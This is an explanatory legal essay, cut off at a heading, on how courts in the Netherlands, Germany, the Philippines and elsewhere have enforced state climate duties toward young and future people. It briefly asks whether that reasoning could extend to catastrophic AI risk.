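# Courts enforcing state duties to future generations: climate rulings and what they imply for catastrophic AI risk

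## How a court can hold a state to duties towards people not yet born

Since 2015, courts in several countries have ordered their governments to do more about climate change. Many of the claimants were young, and many said they were also speaking for people who will live with today's emissions decades from now. A few of these cases challenge a single mine or airport. The most relevant ones here, which lawyers call framework cases, challenge a country's climate policy as a whole.

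*Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a study for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, traces much of the short-termism of democracies to political terms of three to five years. A government that spends money today to prevent harm in 2070 pays before the next election, while many of the people who would benefit do not yet exist and cannot vote. The next government may also drop the policy. A court order, however, binds the state whoever is in office, so a new government inherits it much as it inherits the national debt.

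How firmly the order binds a state depends on its legal basis. Parliament can usually change an ordinary statute, but changing a constitution typically takes a large parliamentary majority or a referendum. Making a rule harder to undo, so that it outlasts the government that made it, is called entrenchment. Thomas Jefferson asked in 1789 whether one generation has the right to bind another through a constitution. Averchenkova and colleagues argue in response that failing to act on climate change may bind later people more severely than any constitutional clause could. This is a good answer where the harm is irreversible, but a weaker one where later voters could change course.

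Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem of timing. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. Either could result from people misusing AI or from AI systems acting against human intentions. No known ruling orders a state to guard against this risk. The question is whether judges' reasoning in climate cases could support such an order, and whether the order would also bind the next government.

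### The steps of a claim

A claimant needs a legal source for the duty, standing to sue, a standard of review that the state can fail, and a remedy. Courts have rejected claims on each of these points.

The duty can come from a human rights treaty, a constitution, a statute or the law of negligence. In a treaty or constitution, claimants usually look for a positive obligation, which requires the state to act to protect a right as well as not violate it. The Dutch Supreme Court found one in the European Convention on Human Rights in *Urgenda v the Netherlands* (2019). Negligence law can impose a duty of care, which requires reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to others. In the United States, claimants have often tried the public trust doctrine, under which public authorities hold certain natural resources as trustees for the public. The doctrine seems suited to these claims because a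 trust can last for generations, but it developed around resources such as navigable waterways, and Koistinen (2025), in *Litigating for the Future*, found that judges have mostly refused to extend it to the atmosphere. The study covers 83 climate cases, from 24 countries and three regional or international bodies, in which the claimants or the court referred to future generations.

Constitutions are a more promising basis, because a growing number of them mention future generations. Araújo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, surveyed all national written constitutions, past and present. Their summary of the same title for the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2022) reports that 81 of 196 constitutions (41%) explicitly referred to future generations in 2021. The rise began in the early 1990s, about two decades after constitutions started to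 address the environment. Averchenkova and colleagues cite the same survey but give the share as "more than half"; Araújo and Koessler's own figure is more reliable. Gallarati, in *The Future Rights of Present Generations*, gave a consistent count of more than 80 constitutions in January 2023. JESC (2025), a Jesuit social centre in Brussels, looked only at the European Union and found constitutional commitments to future generations in 15 of the 27 member states.

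A constitution's mention of future generations may carry little weight in court. Words that appear only in a preamble can influence how judges read other clauses but will rarely compel anyone to act. Malawi's constitution refers to "the rights of future generations", but only in a list of principles meant to guide policy. The Dominican Republic's constitution makes protecting the environment for present and future generations a duty of the state, and Bolivia's gives present and future generations the right to a healthy environment. State duties and rights like these give a claimant something to sue on. Araújo and Koessler found that most current references to future generations are state duties, but that the practical effects often lag behind the text.

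Claimants also need standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Courts have traditionally expected claimants to show an injury of their own, which is difficult when the injury affects almost everyone. Seven of Koistinen's 83 cases failed for lack of standing. In *Kanuk v Alaska* (2014), the Supreme Court of Alaska called it "perverse public policy" to turn injured people away because others are injured too. It still dismissed the case, because it wanted the legislature and the executive to settle the policy first. That argument rests on the separation of powers, the division of authority among legislature, government and courts, and it has defeated many claims that passed the standing test. Since 2010, Kenya's constitution has removed the standing problem by letting people sue over a mere threat to their environmental rights, without proving that anyone has been hurt yet.

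The standard of review is how closely judges examine what the government has done. A court that asks only whether a policy was rational will nearly always side with the state, while one that asks whether the policy matches the scientific evidence may rule against it. Under either standard, judges leave the state some discretion to choose its own goals or means, and much of the argument in these cases is over how much. Norway's Supreme Court ruled against the claimants in 2020, holding that the environmental article of the constitution is more than a declaration of principle but that "the threshold is very high" for enforcing it. South Korea's Constitutional Court, by contrast, reviewed the government more strictly in 2024 because minors and future generations lack representation in politics. Claimants who face scientific doubt can also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that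 a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm.

The mildest remedy a court can give is a declaration that the state has broken the law, which leaves the state to decide what to do about it. An order to meet a target is tougher. The Dutch courts ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% by 2020, compared with 1990. A constitutional court can also strike down a law and set a deadline for its replacement, as Germany's did with parts of the federal climate act in *Neubauer v Germany* (2021). The court sets a deadline because striking down a weak climate law immediately would leave the claimants with no climate law at all.

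Some judges have favoured ordering the state to produce a plan. In 2022, the justice in charge of a deforestation case in Brazil's Supreme Court proposed giving the federal government 60 days to produce one, but a colleague's request for more information halted the vote. The lack of a workable remedy can also defeat a claim that has succeeded on other points. In *Funk v Wolf*, a Pennsylvania court accepted that the environmental clause of the state constitution protects future generations and that the claimants had standing, but it dismissed the case, partly because it did not think a court order would redress the harm.

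### Who counts as a future generation

The Maastricht Principles, a 2023 statement on human rights by a group of legal experts, define future generations as "those generations that do not yet exist but will exist". Judges and claimants use the term more loosely, and their meaning determines who can sue and for what.

Courts sometimes use "future generations" to mean children who are alive now. Colombia's Supreme Court treated the young claimants before it in 2018 as members of future generations, with hardly any explanation. This is the easy case legally, because a ten-year-old who fears for her health in 2070 is a living person with ordinary rights, and a court can protect her without any new theory. As Koistinen points out, the idea that children can represent the unborn becomes weaker the further ahead one looks, so she is a less convincing representative of the people of 2170.

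Other judgments recognise rights held by future generations themselves. The same Colombian ruling did so, and Panama's Supreme Court, reviewing a law on a mining contract in 2023, ranked future generations' rights to life, health and a healthy environment above the rights of investors. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, held in its 2024 judgment against Switzerland that only "those individuals currently alive" have rights under the European Convention. Some scholars think the court was wise to refuse. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* argues for dropping the language of rights and using legally coherent tools instead.

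The German Constitutional Court used one such tool, the objective duty, which binds the state even though no individual holds a matching right to enforce it. Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility toward future generations". The court held that the unborn have no rights under the constitution, but that the state still owes this duty. Since the unborn cannot sue, living people have to sue on the basis of their own rights, and the duty then shapes how the judges interpret those rights.

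Courts often pass over the subject. Claimants invoked the rights of future generations in 30 of the cases that Koistinen studied, and courts used such language in 21. In 18 cases the claimants referred to future generations but the court never mentioned them in its judgment. In another 14 the court mentioned them only when it summarised the claimants' arguments. So when a campaigner or a newspaper reports that a court has protected future generations, the claim is worth checking, because the ruling may have protected teenagers who are already alive.

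Rights for the unborn also face the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A large policy change alters who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually a different set of people is born. Suppose a woman born in 2120 complains that her ancestors burned too much coal. Had they burned less, she would not have been born, so it is hard to say that they made *her* worse off. Critics answer that climate policy is only one of countless things that determine who is conceived, and that the puzzle gives it far too much weight. In any case, the problem mainly affects claims in which a particular unborn person is the victim. It does not affect claims about harm to living children or claims based on an objective duty, which requires no identifiable victim.

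### *Oposa v Factoran*

The best-known early lawsuit on behalf of people not yet born comes from the Philippines. A group of children, represented by their parents and joined by an environmental organisation, brought a class suit in Makati against Fulgencio Factoran, the secretary of the environment. According to the Supreme Court's judgment, *Oposa vs. Factoran*, they claimed to "represent their generation as well as generations yet unborn". They asked the court to make him cancel all existing timber licences in the country and stop granting new ones, before loggers destroyed the remaining virgin rainforest.

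The trial judge dismissed the case. On 30 July 1993 the Supreme Court reinstated it and held that the children could sue on behalf of themselves, others of their generation and future generations. The court based this on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology and on an idea it called intergenerational responsibility.

This was a striking ruling for a top court in 1993, but of the steps above, it gave the children only a legal source and standing. The Supreme Court had decided only that their claim could go ahead. According to Case Compass' digest of *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the children would have to bring the licence holders into the case as parties before a court could grant final relief. The lawsuit never led to the licence cancellations they had asked for.

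The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan has called the case a Pyrrhic victory, and he disputes its legal value as well as its practical value. *The end of cute* (Gatmaytan, 2015) argues that the passage on standing was never binding doctrine and that Philippine litigators have never invoked it, because living claimants can establish standing through their own rights.

In *Segovia v Climate Change Commission* (2017), Justice Leonen of the same court found it "objectionable" to assume that people alive today are qualified to decide what is best for those who come later. Leonen argued that a judgment won in the name of the unborn could bind them, and that it is enough for the present generation to sue in its own right. That seems correct for any harm that arrives within the claimants' lifetimes. If the harm will come only after everyone now alive has died, no claimant's own rights would cover it,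 and a court would have to rely on an objective duty or on something like the *Oposa* theory.

### How often claims against governments succeed

*Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, an annual survey from the London School of Economics, records more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986 (Setzer and Higham, 2026). Of the cases filed against governments since 2015, 215 have reached a country's highest court, and more than half of those ended in favour of climate action.

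That figure overstates the success of framework cases, which are the kind that matter here. It includes many other disputes, such as challenges to individual projects, where a court can simply tell an official to reconsider one decision. Claimants in framework cases ask for much more. At least 49 of these cases have reached a top court, and Setzer and Higham class 18 of the outcomes as positive for climate action and 31 as negative, a success rate of about 37%. A positive outcome does not necessarily mean that the court recognised a duty to the unborn, because the classification only reflects whether the result helped the climate.

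Claimants have won climate cases against governments in countries including the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland, Nepal, Colombia and South Korea. Between them, these and other courts have held that governments must back long-term climate goals with specific near-term measures, that targets must reflect the scientific evidence, and that judges may check whether a government has carried out its legal duties.

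A claimant's chances depend heavily on where they sue. Top courts in South and Southeast Asia have decided a very high proportion of their cases in favour of climate action, which Setzer and Higham attribute to the environmental rights in those countries' constitutions. North American claimants do comparatively badly, partly because of restrictive rules on standing. Many climate cases have reached Germany's highest courts, but their success rate is relatively low, which is easy to overlook because *Neubauer* is so famous.

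## Urgenda v the Netherlands: a court orders a government to cut emissions

In 2007 the Dutch government adopted a climate programme called "Clean and economical", which aimed to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 30% from 1990 levels by 2020. In October 2009 the environment minister told parliament that developed countries needed to cut theirs by 25% to 40% over the same period to stay on "a credible track" towards limiting global warming to 2°C. After 2011 the government settled for a share of the European Union's joint target of 20%. The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) later found that the government had never given a reason based on climate science for the change.

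The Urgenda foundation wrote to the Dutch prime minister in November 2012, asking for a 40% cut in emissions. A junior minister replied that she shared its concerns, but that keeping climate change within acceptable limits required collective, global action. Urgenda then sued the state, on its own behalf and for 886 individuals, and asked the judges to order a cut of 40%, or at least 25%. According to Urgenda, the case was the first in the world in which citizens persuaded a court that their government has a legal duty to prevent dangerous climate change.

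### The 2015 ruling: negligence law

On 24 June 2015 The Hague District Court (2015) ordered the state to cut emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020. Under existing policy the country would have cut them by 17% at most.

The judges made this order even though they held that the constitution's environmental clause, the UN climate convention and EU law gave Urgenda no legal claim against the state, according to a later summary of their ruling by the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019). They also held that Urgenda could not rely directly on the European Convention on Human Rights, because the foundation was not itself a victim of any violation.

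That left ordinary negligence law. To decide whether someone has been careless, Dutch courts use a 1965 judgment known as *Kelderluik*, or "cellar hatch", about a café customer who fell through an open hatch. Judges consider how serious the possible harm is, how likely it is, whether the defendant could foresee it, and how burdensome the precautions would have been. The District Court applied these criteria to the state's climate policy. It found that the possible harm was severe and the chance of it significant, and that the state had not argued that a cut of 25% to 40% would be an undue burden. The climate treaties mattered at this stage after all, because they helped the judges decide how much care to expect.

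Unlike someone who leaves a hatch open, a government can claim political discretion. The court allowed for this by ordering a cut of only 25%, the bottom of the range that climate scientists and climate conferences had called necessary for developed countries. The state had also proposed to cut emissions slowly until 2030 and sharply afterwards. The judges found that this would add significantly to the danger. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years, so a late cut does not undo earlier emissions.

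### The 2018 ruling: human rights

The state appealed on 29 grounds. Urgenda cross-appealed on one, arguing that the District Court should have let it rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, and The Hague Court of Appeal agreed. The Convention's article on victims only governs who may complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Dutch law decides who may sue in the Netherlands, and the Dutch civil code lets an interest group bring a class action for people who could have sued on their own. Because Dutch residents could invoke Article 2, which protects the right to life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life, Urgenda could invoke both on their behalf.

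The appeal judges upheld the 25% order on this basis alone, without relying on the negligence reasoning. This made the duty much harder for a later government to undo, because treaty rights of this kind take precedence over Dutch statutes. A new coalition that passed a weaker climate law would still have had to persuade the courts that the law satisfied the Convention, or withdraw the country from the Convention.

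The state gave several reasons why a 20% cut was enough. One was the "waterbed effect", in which plants elsewhere may emit more if Dutch plants emit less, because the EU caps the total emissions of its power stations and heavy industry. The court replied that other member states were also responsible for cutting emissions, and that the state had not rebutted reports that a surplus of emission permits would prevent the effect before 2050. The state also warned that companies would move abroad, but gave no evidence. It pointed to adaptation, such as higher dikes, without showing that adaptation could prevent the worst consequences of climate change.

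The state's most serious argument was that it could still reach the same goal by cutting emissions faster later. Newer scenarios from the UN's climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), seemed to allow several routes to 2°C, but 87% of them relied on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere with technology that the court considered highly uncertain. The state's own calculations also failed to support its argument. It had derived its 2030 target of a 49% cut from a straight line towards a 95% cut in 2050, and when the judges asked, it confirmed that the same line gave a 28% cut for 2020.

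By 2018 the official forecast of the cut in emissions by 2020 had risen from at most 17% to 23%, with a range of 19% to 27%. Most of the improvement came from a new method of calculation, which raised the estimate of 1990 emissions and so made the later decline look steeper. Total emissions since 1990 were higher than experts had thought. The court refused to accept a policy with a real chance of falling well short of 25%.

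### What the state had already accepted

The state appealed again, this time to the Supreme Court, which rules on questions of law and largely accepts the facts as the appeal court found them. The state had left most of those facts undisputed. It accepted that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, that warming beyond 1.5°C or 2°C could have extremely dire consequences, and that emissions had to fall urgently. It did not dispute that the Netherlands had to contribute to the cuts, or challenge the appeal court's conclusion that people now living faced a serious risk of losing their lives or having their family lives disrupted. In the appeal court, it had not contested Urgenda's claim that inadequate climate policy would lead to hundreds of thousands of victims in Western Europe alone in the second half of this century.

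The parties still disputed whether human rights law obliged the state to act, and whether it required a 25% cut by 2020. But the judges never had to choose between rival experts on whether the danger was real. This matters for using the ruling as a model, because a government that contested the science would force judges to make that choice.

### From a distant danger to a legal minimum

Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state must take suitable measures when it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people's lives or welfare. The Dutch state argued that climate change was too general and too global to count, but the Supreme Court of the Netherlands disagreed. It held that "immediate" means that the risk directly threatens the people concerned, even if it materialises only in the longer term.

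The court drew on European Court of Human Rights judgments about more local dangers. In one, gas exploded at a Turkish landfill after the authorities had known of the risk for years. In another, also against Turkey, the European Court applied Article 8 to pollution that might not occur for 20 to 50 years. The Dutch judges concluded that the Convention also covers a danger that may arrive "a few decades from now" and that threatens much of the population instead of identifiable victims. Extending protection from people living near a landfill to a whole country is a large change, but it is easier to justify in the Netherlands than in most countries because a sharp rise in sea level could make part of the country uninhabitable.

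Relying on the precautionary principle, the Supreme Court held that a state must take preventive measures even when it is uncertain whether a danger will materialise, as long as there is a "sufficiently genuine possibility" that it will. The principle also affected how much the state had to do. The limits of 1.5°C and 2°C are estimates, and the climate could reach a tipping point sooner, so the court reasoned that doubt about the limits called for stricter measures. But the case depended fairly little on precaution because both sides agreed that the threat existed, which makes the ruling weaker authority for acting on a danger that experts dispute.

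The Convention requires a state to take reasonable and suitable measures, but not to guarantee that they succeed or to bear an impossible or disproportionate burden. The state objected that little time was left before the end of 2020 and that Dutch businesses would suffer against foreign competitors. The courts rejected these objections because the order had been in force since 2015, the state had once aimed for a 30% cut, and other EU countries had much stricter climate policies.

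#### Why a small emitter must do its part

The Netherlands produces a small share of the world's greenhouse gases, and the state argued that an extra Dutch cut would have no measurable effect on global temperature. The Supreme Court answered that each country must do "its part", because otherwise every country could excuse itself by pointing to the others. It based this duty partly on the UN climate convention, which requires all countries to act according to their responsibilities and capabilities, and partly on the "no harm" principle of international law, which bars countries from harming each other. It cited the example of several countries that pollute the same river, where each is responsible for its own conduct.

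The court also argued from the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. Every tonne the Netherlands avoids emitting leaves more room in the budget, so "no reduction is negligible". This argument is convincing for climate change, where the danger grows with total emissions, but would be less so for a danger that any one country could cause on its own, because restraint by the others would not prevent it.

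#### How the 25% became binding

A state's duty to do its part does not by itself determine how much it must cut. The Supreme Court accepted that politicians should in principle decide how to divide the world's emission cuts, and that judges should intervene only when a state does less than what is clearly its minimum fair share. To find that minimum, the court used the European Court of Human Rights' "common ground" method, under which judges interpreting the Convention may consider non-binding international texts if those texts express a very widely supported view.

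The number came from the IPCC's 2007 report. It concluded that developed countries would have to emit 25% to 40% less in 2020 than in 1990 to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to about 450 parts per million, which offered a better than even chance of limiting warming to 2°C. The Bali climate conference referred to this part of the report the same year. The conferences in Cancún, Durban and Doha backed the range between 2010 and 2012, and later ones endorsed it again, up to Paris in 2015. EU institutions had meanwhile described a cut of 30% as scientifically necessary. Although none of this bound the Netherlands to a figure, the court saw in it a high degree of international consensus, which it treated as common ground.

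The state objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The court replied that the climate convention rests on the individual responsibility of states. The Netherlands also had very high emissions per person, and the state had not explained why it should do less than the group as a whole. Nor was the court persuaded by the state's promise of faster cuts after 2020, because the state had not explained what measures it had in mind and said only that there "are certainly possibilities".

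The 25% minimum therefore rested partly on the court's finding that the state had failed to show that a lower figure was responsible, given the consensus and the state's own earlier position. The court did not hold that every path below 25% was unlawful, and a government with a detailed and credible plan for catching up might have won this point.

### The ruling protected people already alive

The final judgment in *Urgenda* did not recognise a duty towards people not yet born, although it probably helps them and people often describe the case as a victory for future generations.

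In 2015 the Hague District Court let Urgenda defend the interests of both future Dutch citizens and people in other countries. The state had contested only the foundation's right to speak for people in other countries, and left the question of future Dutch citizens to the judges. Urgenda's statutes committed it to a sustainable society, and the court pointed out that the usual definition of sustainable development includes the needs of future generations.

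On appeal, the state argued that Urgenda could not represent the unborn. The Hague Court of Appeal did not decide this point, because people already living in the Netherlands, particularly the younger ones, would face the effects of climate change in their own lifetimes, and this was enough for the case to go ahead. At the Supreme Court, the claim concerned only the country's current residents. Urgenda argued in its written pleading that the consequences for "the current generation of Dutch residents" were concrete and large enough to bring them under the Convention.

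The Supreme Court's judgment mentions future generations in a passage quoted from the UN climate convention. The court used that passage to show that every country must act, then held that the Dutch state owed its duty to the residents of the Netherlands. This fits the real and immediate risk test, which requires a risk that directly threatens someone and so excludes people who do not yet exist.

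### Did the judges take a political decision?

The Dutch state pressed this objection in all three courts. Climate measures compete with other public interests, and the state listed industry, energy supply, health care, education and defence among those it had to weigh. It argued that the pace of the cuts was a political question, which the separation of powers left to a government with a democratic mandate. It had also told the District Court that an order would harm its position in international negotiations. The state further argued that an order to cut emissions was in effect an order to pass legislation, which Dutch courts may not give.

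The Supreme Court of the Netherlands read that last prohibition narrowly. Judges may not order parliament to pass a law with a particular content, because the political choice belongs to the legislature and a law would also affect people who took no part in the case. But judges may order the state to achieve a goal, as long as they leave it free to decide how. The order to cut emissions by 25% left the state free to close coal plants, change taxes or do something else. Many of the possible measures would require new laws, but the court did not think this made the order impermissible, because the state would still decide what those laws said.

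The court replied to the broader objection by saying that government and parliament have wide discretion over climate policy but must use it within the law. That law includes the European Convention, which the Dutch constitution requires judges to apply. The court regarded legal protection against the government as essential to a democracy, and it thought the threat of dangerous climate change made the situation exceptional. The deputy procurator general and the advocate general, who advised the court before the judgment, had also recommended rejecting the state's appeal.

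This answers the objection only in part. The freedom to choose measures matters less when the main political dispute is about the target, and the judges overruled the government on the target. Their use of conference resolutions is also open to criticism. The court itself acknowledged that states had kept their agreements on emission cuts non-binding "for obvious political reasons". If governments expect judges to enforce such texts later, they may become more careful about what they endorse.

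Even so, the ruling is easier to defend than the general principle of courts setting climate targets. The state had accepted the danger, had itself once called cuts in the 25% to 40% range necessary, and had then chosen a lower figure without showing that it was safe. The judges ordered a 25% cut, the lowest in that range. They would have found it much harder to justify 33%, or any number in a field where governments had never agreed on one.

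### What the government did

The government started to comply before it had lost its final appeal. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands*, a record of the case and its implementation, lists several measures that followed from the 2018 ruling:

- The government ordered the Hemweg coal plant to close by 23 December 2019. The original date was 2024.
- Parliament banned coal power without carbon capture in December 2019. In July 2021 it went further and limited coal plants to 35% of their previous carbon dioxide emissions for 2022 to 2024.
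- A tax on waste disposal now also covered waste from abroad.
- In March 2020 the government doubled that year's budget for green energy subsidies from €2 billion to €4 billion, explicitly to help reach the *Urgenda* target.

In 2019 the Netherlands also adopted a Climate Act with a target of cutting emissions by 49% by 2030. The government was already preparing this law, and the coalition formed in 2017 had announced the same target in its founding agreement. The court therefore shouldn't be credited with the law, though according to International IDEA, the judgment added pressure to move faster.

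The Netherlands met the court-ordered 25% target by the end of 2020 but did not hold that level in the following years, partly because emissions rose again after the Covid-19 lockdowns. International IDEA does not estimate how much of the 2020 cut came from the pandemic, but the rebound suggests that the pandemic made a real difference.

The judgment had little force as an order to cut emissions after 2020, because it set one deadline, 31 December 2020, and no target for any later year. International IDEA classes it as implemented and records no follow-up, even though emissions later rose above the level the court had set. Before the deadline, however, the order did outlast a change of government. It had taken effect in 2015 despite the state's appeals, so the coalition formed in 2017 had to start complying while it was still fighting the case.

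The Supreme Court's interpretation of the Convention does not expire. Dutch governments still have to do their part against dangerous climate change, and lower courts normally follow the Supreme Court. But someone has to bring a new case to turn this general duty into an emissions target for another year.

### The Bonaire case

Greenpeace Netherlands brought a climate case against the Dutch state on behalf of the people of Bonaire, a small Caribbean island that was once a Dutch colony and is now part of the Netherlands. Eight residents sued alongside it. According to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v the Netherlands*, The Hague District Court rejected the residents' individual claims in September 2024 because Greenpeace already represented their interests and they had not shown that climate change affected them in a way that justified separate claims.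 Greenpeace could continue under the same article of the civil code that Urgenda had used.

On 28 January 2026 the court ruled that Dutch policy did not adequately protect the islanders' private and family life, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's summary, *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026). Within 18 months, the state must write emission targets for the whole economy into national legislation, including interim targets up to 2050. By 2030 it must also carry out an adaptation plan that covers Bonaire. The judges also found that the state had discriminated against the islanders by failing to take sufficient and timely adaptation measures. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) calls this finding unique.

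The Bonaire judges could rely on a climate ruling from the European Court of Human Rights, which the Supreme Court did not have in 2019. Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reduction Targets* (2026) describes the Bonaire case as the first recorded Dutch case to apply the framework from the European Court's 2024 judgment against Switzerland.

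The *Urgenda* courts set the size of the emissions cut and left the state to decide whether it needed new legislation, whereas the Bonaire court required legislation and left the state to decide on the numbers. The Bonaire order may run into trouble on appeal, because the Supreme Court allows judges to order the state to reach a goal but not to order a law with a particular content. Requiring a law to contain economy-wide targets up to 2050 is at least close to prescribing its content.

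The government announced its appeal on 10 April 2026. Dutch News' *Dutch government will appeal against Bonaire climate ruling* (2026) cites a report in De Telegraaf that ministers considered the ruling "substantively flawed". Rob Jetten's cabinet later told parliament it would continue the appeal, according to The Daily Herald's *Dutch continue appeal in Bonaire climate case*, and the case was still pending in June 2026. If the higher courts uphold the order, Dutch governments will have to work until 2050 with targets that a court obliged parliament to set.

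## Neubauer v Germany: protecting freedom after 2030 from decisions taken today

The Dutch courts ordered their government to cut emissions faster before a fixed date. In *Neubauer v Germany*, the Federal Constitutional Court let the 2030 emissions target stand but ruled that parliament had planned too little for the years after it.

Parliament had passed the Federal Climate Change Act in late 2019. The Act required Germany to emit at least 55% less greenhouse gas in 2030 than in 1990, and it set annual limits for energy, industry, transport, buildings, agriculture and waste. Transport, for example, could emit 150 million tonnes in 2020 but only 95 million in 2030. The government had to set limits for the years after 2030 in 2025, by ordinance, a regulation that ministers issue without passing a new law. Parliament had to agree, but if it did not discuss the ordinance within six sitting weeks,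 the Act treated it as having agreed.

Germany's long-term goal was greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050, meaning it would emit no more than forests, soils and other sinks absorb. The Act mentioned this goal only as a commitment on which it was based. It also ruled out individual legal claims under its provisions, so anyone who wanted stricter limits had to argue from the Basic Law, Germany's constitution.

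### Who could complain

Four groups filed constitutional complaints, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). The first group, 11 people in Germany and two environmental associations, filed in 2018, before the Act existed, and complained that the state had failed to act. Ten German minors brought another complaint, nine people living on German islands or near the coast brought a third, and a group of 12 people from Bangladesh and three from Nepal brought a fourth. The case is usually named after one complainant, Luisa Neubauer of the Fridays for Future movement. The federal government and the Bundestag, the German parliament, argued that the court should not consider the complaints.

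People who bring a constitutional complaint in Germany must show that the state directly and presently affects their own basic rights. In Neubauer, most of the harm lay decades ahead. The court accepted the complaints anyway, relying partly on its earlier decision about a nuclear reactor, because nobody could reverse the chain of events once it had begun, and by the time the harm arrived it might be too late to complain.

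It also did not matter that almost everyone in Germany was in the same position. In *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Mathias Hong compares this to a bomb that kills everyone in a town. He argues that the bomb violates each resident's right to life, and that it would be cynical to deny this just because it kills them all.

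The two associations wanted to sue as "advocates of nature", but the court held that they had no standing because Article 20a of the Basic Law, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, creates no individual rights. The judges admitted that the article would have more effect if associations could enforce it, but parliament had chosen not to allow this. Winter (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effect of Fundamental Rights*, finds the result inconsistent because German law lets companies, which are also legal constructs, invoke economic rights. Winter asks why an association could not invoke the right to health on behalf of its members.

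The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal had standing to argue that Germany had failed to protect them. The court left open whether Germany has a duty to protect people abroad from climate change, and held that it had not breached one in any case. Germany can protect its own residents both by cutting emissions and by adapting to a warmer climate, but it has no authority to redesign cities or raise dykes in Bangladesh. These complainants were the most exposed to climate change of anyone in the case, but they could not bring the successful claim about freedom, because future German restrictions on emissions would not apply to them.

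### Why the claim about life and health failed

The complainants relied mainly on the right to life and physical integrity. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that this right obliges the state to protect people against climate change, including heatwaves and floods. It then applied a test for breach that governments rarely fail. A court will find a breach only if the state has taken no precautions at all, its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or they fall significantly short of the goal.

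The test is lenient because the state can usually fulfil a duty to protect in many ways, and the court leaves the choice to parliament. When a right instead forbids the state to do something, judges can tell it to stop.

The 2019 Act aimed for climate neutrality and did not rely on adaptation alone. A plan to cut emissions without aiming for neutrality would have been manifestly unsuitable, since warming continues until emissions reach net zero. Letting climate change run its course and only adapting to it would have been completely inadequate.

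The complainants also attacked the Act's level of ambition, and they lost on each point:

- They argued that the constitution requires a limit of 1.5°C, whereas the Act adopted the goal of the Paris Agreement, which is well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C. The court replied that science can describe the risks at each temperature, but that deciding how much warming to accept is a value judgement.
- They argued that the cuts planned up to 2030 were too small even for the Paris goal. The court agreed that parliament had probably designed them for 2°C. But it saw no proof that adaptation, such as fresh-air corridors in cities and better flood protection, would fail to keep the remaining danger to health within constitutional limits.
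- They pointed out that existing policies would not even achieve the planned cuts. Two studies commissioned by public authorities predicted a reduction of 51% or 52% by 2030 instead of 55%. The court answered that the government still had time to close the gap.

The last answer is especially generous, because it gave the state credit for measures that it had not yet taken.

Some complainants also claimed a right to an "ecological minimum standard of living". The court did not decide whether the constitution contains such a right. Quoting its earlier decision about a particle collider, it said existing rights already require protection against environmental damage "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". But Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate law, and the judges thought this framework could at least help prevent a catastrophe.

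### How a law for the 2020s can restrict freedom in the 2030s

The successful argument started from the restrictions that people would face once Germany had to cut emissions much faster. It has five steps:

1. Article 20a obliges the state to act against climate change. Warming stops only when emissions reach neutrality, so the article requires neutrality. Parliament supplied the temperature limit when it based the Act on the Paris Agreement.
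2. The temperature rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, and the budget is finite.
3. Nobody can yet remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale. Each tonne that the law permits today uses up part of the budget for good.
4. As the budget shrinks, the duty to protect the climate gains weight against other constitutional interests. The constitution itself will then require limits on emissions that would seem unreasonable today.
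5. Almost everything people do causes emissions, including travelling, heating a home and buying clothes, so these limits could restrict nearly every kind of freedom. A law that permits high emissions now already affects that later freedom, and the state must justify the effect and spread the burden fairly over time.

The court described constitutional rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", which means they also protect people's liberty later in life against burdens that today's laws push into the future. It said such laws have an "advance interference-like effect" on that liberty. South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in 2024.

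The fourth step matters most because the state itself makes the law that will restrict people's freedom in the 2030s. This let the court treat the Act as close to an interference by the state, which judges examine much more strictly than a failure to protect. Winter adds that the Act allocates permitted emissions to each sector, so the state authorises them and bears responsibility for the consequences. The court therefore found that the emission limits unjustifiably restricted freedom, even though they met the state's duty to protect health.

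Hong argues on Verfassungsblog that the right to intertemporal freedom is new but follows convincingly from the existing constitution, because a restriction the state will certainly have to impose is different from a danger it merely fails to prevent. Hong thus rejects the suspicion some readers may have that the judges invented the right because the ordinary duty to protect had not given them the result they wanted. The argument is sound as long as the later restrictions really are unavoidable. It would be much weaker for a danger such as AI, which has no measurable budget that today's decisions use up.

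Germany's small share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, about 2%, did not excuse it from acting. The Dutch Supreme Court had rejected the same excuse, and the German judges added that a country that depends on other countries' cuts must avoid giving them a reason to doubt that it will make its own.

### Working through the carbon budget

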